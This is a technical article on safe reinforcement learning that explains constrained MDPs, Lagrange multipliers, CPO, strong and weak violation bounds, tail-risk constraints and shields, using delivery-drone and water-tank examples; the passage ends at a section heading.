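# Safe reinforcement learning under constraints: how it handles uncertainty, and the case against optimisation as its frame

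## What safe reinforcement learning sets out to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical signal, the reward. The agent is never shown the right action. Instead, the learning algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely next time. The method has produced superhuman Go players, and engineers have tried it on robots, cars and medical treatment. Safe reinforcement learning also aims to limit harm. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015), the early survey that defined the field, describes it as learning to maximise expected reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha,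 Ravish and colleagues, 2026) requires safety during both training and deployment. An agent that crashes a thousand times in training but never afterwards can meet the first definition, because of its "and/or", but not the second.

### Trial and error

At each step, a drone delivering packages in a city is in some state, which covers its position, speed and battery charge. It takes an action, such as flying north, then receives a reward and arrives in a new state. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the drone got there.

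A policy π is the rule by which the agent picks actions. It may be random, in which case π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The return is the total reward, usually discounted, that a policy collects over a run. Chance affects every run, so ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots \mid \pi\,\right]$$

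Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over all the runs π can produce.

With a known P and a small number of states, a computer can work out the best policy without flying. Usually P is unknown, and the agent has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. One common scheme takes the action with the best record most of the time and a random action otherwise. García and Fernández observe that most such schemes are "blind to the risk of actions", since a random choice is as likely to pick the turn into a wall as the turn away from it. An agent that starts with no knowledge must therefore risk harm to find out what is safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this problem, came with the example of a factory robot arm that starts its training by flailing at random while people work nearby.

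Training in a simulator is safe because a simulated crash hurts nobody, but what an agent learns there carries over only if the simulator resembles the real world closely enough. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected training to move into the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that even after training, when an agent has stopped exploring and follows its best current knowledge, it may still choose unsafe actions. In one of their demonstrations, a simulated drone had to carry a package past buildings while wind pushed it off course with a probability of 5% at each step. Without any safety mechanism beyond the reward, the agent settled on the shortest and narrowest path, which ran a relatively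 high risk of hitting a building. The learning had worked, but the reward function made some risk worth taking.

### A separate signal for harm

If the reward alone does not keep the drone off the walls, one remedy is to measure harm on its own scale. A cost is a second signal c(s,a), separate from the reward, that counts harm: 1 for a collision, say, and 0 otherwise. A policy then has an expected total cost, with the same form as its expected return:

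$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \cdots \mid \pi\,\right]$$

The designer can now set a limit d and require that J_c(π) ≤ d. An MDP with such a requirement is called a constrained MDP, or CMDP.

Ray and colleagues defend the separation by analogy with ordinary safety engineering, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, whatever its task. They add that a reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, while a cost function for striking a human applies to both jobs.

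A limit on expected cost applies only to the average, so it permits some runs to end badly as long as enough others go well. Kushwaha and colleagues contrast it with a constraint that must hold at every step, such as a limit on the torque in a robot's joint, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. The type of constraint a designer needs depends on the harm. A delivery company might accept a limit on the average number of scratched rotors, but it would probably want a constraint that holds at every step to protect pedestrians from injury.

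*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that many benchmark comparisons look only at the return and cost of the final policy. By that measure, an agent that crashed five times in training can score the same as one that crashed five thousand times. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring the average cost over the whole of training.

### Penalise, constrain or block

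Könighofer and colleagues sort responses to danger into three kinds. The designer can put a penalty for harm into the reward, keep the cost separate and constrain it, or use a shield, a component outside the learner that blocks unsafe actions. In 2015, García and Fernández divided the field into methods that change what the agent optimises and methods that change how it explores. Constraints were then only one of four ways of changing the objective, but Kushwaha and colleagues report that they have since become the prevalent formalism.

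The penalty is the easiest of these to add and guarantees the least. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fare is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer could raise the fine, but Ray and colleagues note that nobody can tell before running the algorithm which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too severe may keep the agent from learning anything. Even a penalty that produces a safe final policy does not limit the harm done during training.

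Any reward function that adds up trips and crashes implies a tolerable crash rate, whether or not anybody chose it. Suppose a completed trip scores 1, a parked car 0 and a crash −99. A car that completes 99 trips out of 100 and crashes on the other then scores exactly as much as a parked car, and by this reward function any car that crashes less often ought to be on the road. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) contains this calculation for nine reward functions from published research. Seven of the nine gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to a car that stays parked. None required safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where the standards of the road do not apply.)

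The researchers who wrote those reward functions had some reason to keep the collision penalty mild. Under a heavy penalty, an untrained agent may correctly learn that its own driving is too dangerous and never move again. A mild penalty keeps it driving and learning, but the penalty then has to rise as the driving improves, which a fixed number in the reward function cannot do. Constrained methods typically make this adjustment automatically. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the penalty until the agent meets it.

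The same trouble appears outside driving. *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general by Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), describes a neural network that had to do without half of its parameters. Finding a penalty that achieved this took seven full training runs. For some problems, no penalty works. One example is minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. Adding c·sin x to the objective gives x = π/2 when c is below 1 and x = 0 when c is above 1, but the correct answer lies in between. Ramirez and colleagues also see a problem for accountability, because lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning, while relaxing a stated limit is a change that others can see and contest. They object to penalties only for requirements that are not negotiable, and consider them a reasonable tool for preferences.

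A designer can approximate a real limit more closely by penalising only the excess over it. But according to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty of this type typically matches the constrained problem only as its coefficient goes to infinity. Large coefficients make learning noisy and the resulting behaviour overcautious.

A constraint at least specifies what counts as safe, but it does not ensure that the agent complies. The usual constrained methods move towards a safe policy but, as *ProSh* (2025) points out, carry no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the final policy. Blocking gives the strongest guarantee of the three approaches, because the shield acts on every step from the start of training. However, someone must supply a model of the world from which to compute what is unsafe, and the guarantee holds only as far as that model is accurate.

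### A drone with two routes

Suppose now that the delivery drone has only two routes to its destination. The short route runs between two buildings, gives a reward of 10 per flight and has a collision probability of 0.10. The long route goes around the buildings, gives a reward of 6 and has a collision probability of 0.01. The operator limits the collision probability to 0.04 per flight. With a cost of 1 per collision, each route's expected cost equals its collision probability. The short route exceeds the limit, and the long route uses only a quarter of it.

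So far we have taken the numbers as given. In practice, an operator has four reasons to be unsure how a flight will turn out.

One kind of uncertainty, which the literature calls aleatoric, comes from chance in the world itself, and further data will not remove it. Even an operator who knows that the figure of 0.10 is exactly right cannot tell which flight a gust will push into a wall. An average can hide much of this uncertainty. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an expected return of 311 and another of 310, leaving aside a small term common to both. The first is better by the ordinary objective, but its worst outcome is 44, while the second's is still 310. Most people who had only a single run would choose the second.

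The transition probabilities may also be wrong. Suppose the operator estimated the 0.10 from two collisions in twenty flights on the short route. This is weak evidence, because a route with a true collision probability of 0.04 would produce two or more collisions in twenty flights about one time in five. The short route might therefore be within the limit. This uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge. More flights would reduce it, but they would have to take the short route between the buildings and risk more collisions.

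The designer may also not know the right reward or cost. The cost signal counts a brush against a wall and a fall onto a playground as one collision each, and it leaves out noise and near misses. More flights do not help, because the same rule scores all of them. Information from the residents or the operator about what people want could help. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a constraint needs a cost function, which a designer can get as wrong as the reward, so constrained learning may only move the problem. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. That is a fair answer to the charge that constrained learning and learning from human judgements are rivals, but it leaves open how wrong a learned cost might be.

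Finally, the drone may not know its current state. In fog, with a poor position signal, its software may place it in the middle of the passage when it is a metre from the wall, and an action that would be safe in the middle could cause a crash. The model for this case is the partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives only partial information about the state. Könighofer and colleagues warn that computing policies for such models is hard, and that no algorithm can answer some questions about them. A cautious designer can permit fewer actions than are actually safe.

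A method that handles one of these uncertainties may do nothing for the others. For example, a shield built on exact wind statistics can handle gusts very well and still rely on a faulty position signal.

### The dispute over the starting point

Constraints and shields both assume an agent that maximises something, and then limit it. A constraint narrows the set of policies the agent may choose from, while a shield removes actions. Critics question this starting point. Sarma (2026) argues in *Agency and Architectural Limits* that a system whose every step serves to maximise a single number can only weigh a boundary against other gains, however heavily, and cannot stop on the grounds that continuing is forbidden. Her immediate target is the large language model trained on human ratings, but the argument applies to optimisation in general. The opposing view is that safe behaviour is the solution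 to a well-posed maximisation problem, and that the task is to pose the problem well. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as maximising. A shield operates outside the learner and blocks actions regardless of reward, so a drone with a shield is arguably no longer a pure maximiser, even if its learner is.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this, and they answer different questions. Mathematical proofs establish what a constraint or a shield achieves when the model is correct. Statistical guarantees extend some of these results, at a stated confidence level, to agents that must estimate the model from data. Simulation experiments test whether the algorithms stay within their limits when neural networks replace the exact calculations used in the proofs. Evidence from language models and deployed systems also involves people, whose wishes no one has fully written down. The critics' claim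 that some boundaries should never be traded for reward rests instead on formal results about what a reward function can express and on philosophical arguments about what it means to follow a norm.

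## Proofs about constrained optimisation

Even with a safety limit, one can compute the best policy without trial and error when the model is known and there are few states. Learning algorithms for larger problems use the same mathematics, although several of its assumptions fail there.

### A linear programme over frequencies

In its general form, a constrained MDP may have several cost functions, c₁ to c_m, each with its own limit, d₁ to d_m, and the agent starts in a state drawn from a distribution ρ. The task is

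$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Searching directly over policies is awkward, because a change of action in one state also changes how often the agent reaches all the others. The standard method works instead with the frequencies of state-action pairs:

$$x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\big[\,q_0(s,a)+\gamma\,q_1(s,a)+\gamma^2 q_2(s,a)+\cdots\big]$$

Here q_t(s,a) is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. The result, x(s,a), is the discounted share of its time that the agent spends on this pair, and the factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. The return is the sum of x(s,a)·r(s,a) over all pairs, divided by 1−γ, and each expected cost has the same form. Only some sets of shares are possible, because the time spent in a state has to match the rate at which the agent starts there or arrives from elsewhere:

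$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')$$

The return, the costs and this balance condition are all linear in x, so the problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently at moderate size. Dividing x(s,a) by the total for state s gives the policy π(a|s).

Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) with the proof that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one action in each state. The number of rows in the CMDP's linear programme limits how much randomness the constraints add. The programme has one row per state and one per cost, and any linear programme with a solution has an optimal one with no more positive entries than rows. Every state that the agent visits needs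 at least one positive entry, which leaves at most m for second actions, where m is the number of costs. With a single cost, the agent has to randomise in at most one state.

The delivery drone has only one decision to make. If it takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 10p + 6(1−p) = 6 + 4p and its collision probability is 0.01 + 0.09p. The limit of 0.04 allows p to be at most 1/3, which gives an expected return of 7.33. Without randomising, the only policy within the limit is always to take the long route, which has a return of 6.

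An operator might object to this solution because, on one flight in three, the drone passes between the buildings with a collision probability of 0.10, two and a half times the limit. The solution meets the limit only when the probability is averaged over the random choice of route. If the limit must hold for each flight after the route is chosen, the drone must always go the long way round.

### The price of a collision

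Larger problems have too many states for a linear programme, and most algorithms use a price instead. The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price in reward per unit of cost. For a single constraint, it turns the problem into the Lagrangian

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

For a fixed multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, so any existing algorithm can be used. Let g(λ) be the maximum. A policy within the limit has J_c(π) − d ≤ 0, so its L is at least as high as its return, and g(λ) is therefore at least as high as the best return within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimises g(λ), which gives the tightest of these upper bounds.

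For the drone, the short route gives L = 10 − 0.06λ and the long route gives L = 6 + 0.03λ. The function g is the higher of these two lines, and it is lowest where they cross, at λ = 4/0.09 = 44.4. Its value there is 7.33, which equals the return of the best mix.

The multiplier also measures how fast return rises as the limit is loosened. If the operator loosens the limit from 0.04 to 0.05, the drone can take the short route on 4/9 of its flights, and its average return rises by 44.4 × 0.01, or 0.44, to 7.78. By choosing the limit, the operator has in effect set the penalty for a collision at 44.4, the reward for nearly four and a half short flights. The multiplier is the same for any limit between 0.01 and 0.10. Above 0.10 the constraint no longer binds and the multiplier is zero.

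No fixed penalty per collision makes the mix of one third the drone's only best policy. At a penalty of 44, the short route scores higher on every flight, and at 45 the long route does. At exactly 44.4, the right penalty, both routes score 5.56, so every mix of them ties, including always taking the short route.

### When the best price gives the best return

In the drone example, the lowest value of g equals the best return within the limit. In other constrained problems, this minimum can be better than anything achievable within the constraints, and the difference is called the duality gap. The cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, which no penalty could solve, has such a gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that constrained reinforcement learning has no gap, even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

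Their proof treats the best achievable return as a function of the limit. Averaging the state-action frequencies of the best policies for two different limits gives frequencies that also satisfy the balance condition, because that condition is linear. Some policy therefore produces exactly those frequencies, and its return and cost are the averages of the original two. The curve of best return against limit is therefore concave, and at every point it touches a straight line above it whose slope is the Lagrange multiplier. The cosine problem has a gap because it requires a single value of x. Randomising between 0 and π/2 could close it.

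The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs. It also requires Slater's condition, which is that at least one policy meets every limit by some margin. The drone's long route does so with a margin of 0.03. This margin keeps the Lagrange multipliers finite. In a run of H steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, the multipliers add up to at most H/ξ, where ξ is the margin. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to restrict the search for the multipliers.

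The theorem covers all possible policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues showed that if the network can come within ε of any policy, the resulting error is at most proportional to ε/(1−γ). They concede that the networks in use mostly output an average action and sometimes a spread, which is not enough to approximate every distribution. For example, a network that gives the drone one heading with some spread cannot mix two separate routes, and a heading halfway between them may point at a building.

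The convergence result also assumes that the learning algorithm finds a near-optimal policy for every penalty weight. In a small test, an agent had to reach a goal while keeping its probability of crossing an unsafe bridge to at most 1%. The gap effectively vanished when the researchers solved the problem exactly for each penalty weight. With a single learning step per weight, the gap closed more slowly and only approximately.

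The result also depends on known transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs a case and shows by direct calculation that the gap reappears when those probabilities may lie anywhere in a range, and closes again when the range shrinks to a point.

### Searching for the price

The usual way to find the multiplier is a loop with three steps:

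1. Hold λ fixed and train a policy on the reward r − λc.
2. Run the policy and measure its expected cost J_c.
3. Replace λ by λ + η(J_c − d), or by zero if that is negative, and start again.

The step size η controls how fast the Lagrange multiplier changes. The multiplier rises when the policy is over the limit and falls when the policy is under it. Training to completion in step 1 takes a lot of computation, so primal-dual methods improve the policy only slightly before they update the multiplier.

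Suppose the drone's operator starts at λ = 0 with η = 200 and finds the best route in every round. The short route exceeds the limit by 0.06, so λ rises by 12 per round, to 12, 24, 36 and then 48. At 48 the long route is better. It is 0.03 below the limit, so λ falls by 6 to 42, and the short route is best again. λ then repeats 42, 54, 48, and the drone flies short, long, long. Over each cycle it takes the short route exactly one third of the time, as it should. But an operator who stops the loop and keeps the latest policy gets a drone that either always takes the short route between the buildings or never does.

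Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this failure also occurs outside the drone example. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the sites, and from a site it may stay or return. The best policy tosses a fair coin at every step. The alternative is to give each site a fixed weight and the base a weight of 1. If both sites weigh less than 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If one site weighs more than 1 and more than the other, the agent stays there forever. If both weigh exactly 1, all policies tie.

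Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by training one policy that takes the current multipliers as an input alongside the state, and by continuing to update the multipliers after deployment. Under Slater's condition and some technical assumptions, the long-run averages then meet every requirement with probability 1, and the long-run reward is below the best possible by at most an amount proportional to η. The multipliers record how far the agent has fallen behind on each requirement. An ordinary primal-dual method also switches between policies, but it has to relearn the new policy each time the multipliers change. In their example, this took about 8,000 iterations, during which the shortfall kept growing.

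When an agent must share its time between two sites, it works as intended if it makes up later for time it missed earlier. This kind of offsetting is harder to accept for collisions, because it lets two careful flights compensate for a dangerous one.

### Small steps within the limit

The loop corrects a violation only after it has happened. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) set out to keep every policy during training close to the limit. Their algorithm, CPO, starts from a policy that meets the limit and estimates the cost of each new policy before adopting it.

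The difficulty is that all the data come from the current policy π_k. CPO uses them to estimate the cost advantage A_c(s,a), which is the extra expected cost of taking action a once in state s and following π_k afterwards, compared with following π_k throughout. The reward advantage A(s,a) has the same definition with reward in place of cost. The update is then

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ &\mathbb{E}\,[A(s,a)]\\ \text{subject to}\ \ &J_c(\pi_k)+\tfrac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\,[A_c(s,a)]\le d,\\ &\bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

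The averages use actions from the new policy but states from the old one. This approximation is accurate only while the two policies visit roughly the same states, so the last line limits the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the new policy and the old. The policies that satisfy this limit form the trust region.

The drone makes only one decision, so changing its policy can't change which states it visits later, and the cost estimate is exact. With δ = 0.01 and a starting short-route probability of 0.1, CPO raises the probability to about 0.14, then 0.20, and reaches one third on the fifth update, where the constraint stops it. Unlike the loop over prices, CPO ends on the right mix and never exceeds the limit along the way.

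With many states the estimate can be wrong, and Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the damage:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here ε_c is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The square in the denominator makes the bound weak for long tasks. With δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the excess is at most 1.3 when γ = 0.9 and at most 140 when γ = 0.99. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can accumulate a discounted total above 100 when γ = 0.99, so the bound does not exclude any possible violation.

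Achiam and colleagues had also derived an update that never exceeds the limit, but its steps are too small to be useful when γ is close to 1. CPO gives up that guarantee to take larger steps. The software then only approximates CPO's update. According to *TRC* (2023), a later trust-region method, it replaces the reward and cost terms with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic one. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists CPO as having no theoretical guarantee of safety during or after training. That seems fair for the algorithm people run, although *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still introduces CPO as a method that bounds the worst violation at each update.

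### What a constraint can bound

The constraints discussed so far all limit the mean cost. Wachi and colleagues compare seven kinds of constraint. Some apply to a whole run and others to each step, and they may limit an expectation, limit a probability, or allow no exceptions. A constraint can also limit the tail of the cost distribution. The conditional value at risk at 5% is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs, and *TRC* bases its constraint on a measure of this type.

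The choice matters even for policies with the same mean. Consider three delivery fleets whose damage per run, in some unit of money, averages 4:

| Fleet | Damage | Mean | Runs above 10 | Mean of worst 5% | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady wear | 4 on every run | 4 | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Frequent accidents | 20 on 20% of runs | 4 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Rare disasters | 400 on 1% of runs | 4 | 1% | 80 | 400 |

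All three fleets meet a limit of 4 on mean damage, although one of them occasionally does 400 in a single run. If at most 5% of runs may exceed 10, the fleet with frequent accidents fails but the one with rare disasters passes, because a probability constraint makes no distinction between damage of 11 and damage of 400. A limit of 30 on the mean of the worst 5% of runs rules out the fleet with rare disasters but allows the one with frequent accidents. Only the steady fleet meets a limit of 10 on every run. A tail constraint is the natural choice where the size of a disaster matters, provided the designer can estimate the tail, which takes many runs when disasters are rare.

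Constraints on the probability of an unsafe step are hard to solve directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, which is to limit the expected number of unsafe steps per run. This works because the probability of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number. An agent with an expected 0.04 unsafe steps per run, for example, has at most a 4% chance of taking any. The substitute can be much stricter than the original constraint, because a run with fifty unsafe steps counts fifty times in the expectation but once in the probability.

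An algorithm can limit the cost of every run by tracking the cost accumulated so far. Sootla and colleagues (2022) add the remaining budget z to the state and subtract each cost from it as it occurs. The agent receives the normal reward while z is at least zero and minus infinity once z is negative, so an optimal policy never exceeds the budget if it can avoid doing so. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) replaces the infinite penalty with a bounded one, which makes it possible to prove how much reward and safety the agent loses while learning.

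A constraint that must hold on every run can also be impossible to meet. Both of the drone's routes carry some risk, so no policy that delivers packages can guarantee zero collisions. The operator has to accept some probability of harm or leave the drone on the ground.

### Averages that hide violations

A theorem about the optimal policy does not cover the policies an agent tries while learning. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by direct interaction under a limit on mean cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have one only after convergence, and one has a guarantee that also covers training.

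Even proofs about training can conceal violations, depending on how they add them up. Over T rounds of learning, the weak and the strong measures of total violation are

$$V_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big),\qquad V_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\;J_c(\pi_t)-d\big).$$

In the weak sum, a cautious round can cancel a dangerous one. In the drone's repeating cycle, the short route adds 0.06 and the two long flights subtract 0.03 each, so after 3,000 rounds the weak violation is zero, while the strong violation is 60. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best safe policy, also has weak and strong versions. Weak regret is zero here too, because the illegal gains on the short route offset the losses on the long one. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reject the weak version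 for most real applications, since a car cannot make up for past crashes by driving with extra care.

Strong guarantees took longer. In 2020 Efroni and colleagues achieved a strong violation that grows like √T, but only by solving large linear programmes. Their faster primal-dual method had only weak guarantees. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) removed the cancellation for a Lagrangian method, but the method has a slower inner calculation and needs to know a strictly safe policy in advance. In 2024 Müller and colleagues introduced a primal-dual method whose strong violation grows like T^0.93. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an average violation of 0.38 per round, compared with 0.001 for √T.

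Stradi and colleagues reached a √T bound with a primal-dual method by no longer searching for a multiplier that balances reward against the constraint. They set the multiplier to zero when an optimistic estimate of the current policy's cost is within the limit, and otherwise to a value so high that no policy can gain by violating the constraint. To set the high value, the designer must know how large a safety margin is achievable.

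A low total does not ensure that the final policy is safe, and operators normally deploy only that policy. The classical proofs for primal-dual methods apply to a mixture, which picks at random from all the policies training produced. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) objects that this requires storing all of those policies, and that any policy the mixture picks may violate the limit badly. Recent work therefore aims at guarantees for the last iterate, the policy that training ends with.

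The main tool is a small bonus for randomness, which adds 0.5 times the entropy of the drone's choice (a measure of its unpredictability) to the reward. The best probability of taking the short route then falls smoothly as the multiplier λ rises, instead of jumping between one and zero, and it is exactly one third at λ = 48.3. With the same step size of 200, the loop that cycled forever now settles at that value of λ within about eight rounds. Lu and colleagues demonstrate the effect on a problem that also has a single choice between two actions under one constraint. The older primal-dual method oscillates, while theirs converges to the best policy within the limit. In larger problems the bonus slightly distorts the answer, so the proofs require a smaller bonus for greater accuracy, and learning slows down.

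Newer methods need considerably fewer policy updates or runs to reach a given accuracy. Lu and colleagues proved that their primal-dual method comes within ε of the best return and of the limits after a number of policy updates that grows like 1/ε^3.5, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many updates. In their comparison, halving the error with the 2024 method of Müller and colleagues takes 1,024 times as many. Lu and colleagues' proof also drops the common assumption that the agent may start in any state, which would not hold for a drone that always takes off from the same depot. For agents that must explore an unknown environment, Tran and colleagues reduced the number of runs needed from the order of 1/ε^14 to 1/ε^6 in problems with few states. They also gave the first such guarantee for large state spaces with a suitable mathematical structure.

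A last-iterate guarantee covers only the final policy. Even with the entropy bonus, the drone's loop starts with a Lagrange multiplier of zero, and the drone takes the short route on more than 97% of its flights in each of the first three rounds.

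## Proofs about shields

A shield can prevent violations early in training because it acts from the first step. Its designer needs a model of the environment and a rule that separates safe from unsafe behaviour. The calculation doesn't use the reward, so a shield, like a separate cost function, can serve for several tasks.

### From a rule to a set of safe actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, showed how to compute a shield automatically. Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes an inlet valve and tries to save heating energy. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, while up to 1 litre per second flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and every valve setting has to last at least three seconds to limit wear. The rule is written in linear temporal logic, a formal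 language for statements about sequences of events, in which G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". The part about closing the valve becomes

$$G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow(XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)$$

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that follows the run and enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule. The designer adds a second automaton, the abstraction, which lists everything the environment might do but gives no probabilities. For the tank, it specifies how far the water level can move in one second. Together, the tank's two automata define a game with 602 states, in which the agent picks valve settings and an opponent picks the worst possible change in water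 level for the agent.

An algorithm solves this game backwards, starting with the set of states in which the run has already broken the rule. It adds every state from which the opponent can force the run into the set, and repeats this until the set reaches a fixed point, when a pass adds nothing new. Könighofer and colleagues call the added states dangerous, and note that the calculation takes time proportional to the size of the game's graph. In any state outside the set, the agent has at least one action that keeps it outside whatever the opponent does, and the shield allows all such actions and no others.

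The tank's shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. The level is still safe at that point, but the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent using one of these shields never breaks the rule, because it starts outside the dangerous set and every allowed action keeps it there. They also proved that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction, the action could lead to a violation that no later behaviour could rule out.

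Both proofs depend on the abstraction. If the inflow once reached 3 litres per second, the run would leave the behaviours the designer listed. The construction counts this as a win for the agent, so the shield would allow every action from then on. An abstraction that lists too many behaviours makes the shield too restrictive. Because the abstraction contains no probabilities, the shield guards against a gust that occurs once a year as strictly as one that occurs every minute.

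### Offering a list or overwriting a choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Preemptive shields leave the final choice to the agent, but they require a learning algorithm that can accept a list of allowed actions. Post-posed shields work with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has already been trained without a shield.

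If the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, the agent in effect faces a new MDP without the unsafe actions, in which each state also records the shield's state. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs therefore converges on this one. The same holds if the shield overwrites unsafe choices, provided that it always replaces an unsafe choice in the same way or with the same probabilities. In both cases the agent generally has to observe the shield's state. For the tank, this includes how long ago the valve last moved, since that determines which settings are available. The argument fails if the shield changes during training, so the convergence proof does not cover Könighofer and colleagues' suggestion that a shield could relax its threshold as the agent becomes more proficient.

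Overwriting also makes it unclear which action to credit. Suppose the agent proposes to open the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The learner can penalise the proposal or assign it the reward for keeping the valve closed. If it assigns the reward, the agent has no reason to stop making unsafe proposals. A penalty discourages them but, according to Alshiekh and colleagues, does not guarantee that the final policy makes none. Either way, the operator has to leave the shield on after training.

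### Clearing one step at a time

An absolute shield could only keep the delivery drone at the depot, since both routes carry some risk. Könighofer and colleagues propose lowering the requirement where no safe action exists. Their probabilistic shield puts the probabilities back into the model. It allows an action if the agent could still, after taking it, keep the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps at or below a threshold ε. They limit the horizon because even a tiny risk at every step becomes a near certainty over an unlimited run.

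The lowest achievable probability V_h(s) again comes from working backwards:

$$V_h(s)=\min_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h-1}(s')$$

Unsafe states have the value 1, and with no steps left all other states have the value 0.

A chain of four steps shows the weakness of this definition. At each step, action A carries no risk and action B fails with probability 0.1. The probability of failure over the whole run must be at most 0.1, so the agent should take B at most once. Suppose it takes B at the first step and survives. The shield will allow B again, because the agent could still take A for the rest of the run, and the risk from this point on would be only 0.1. The same is true at every step, so an agent that always takes B fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, more than three times the limit.

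Könighofer and colleagues point out this problem and still prefer the definition. They object that a method that remembers past risks tends to be conservative and hard to compute, and blocks actions because of dangers the agent has already escaped. A shield could also forbid B altogether, which works on the chain, but in other MDPs this would block every action even though safe policies exist. The objection to memory is reasonable if the operator cares only about the risk still ahead, but an operator with a limit per mission needs to bound the risk over the whole run, and checking each step separately does not do that.

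### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

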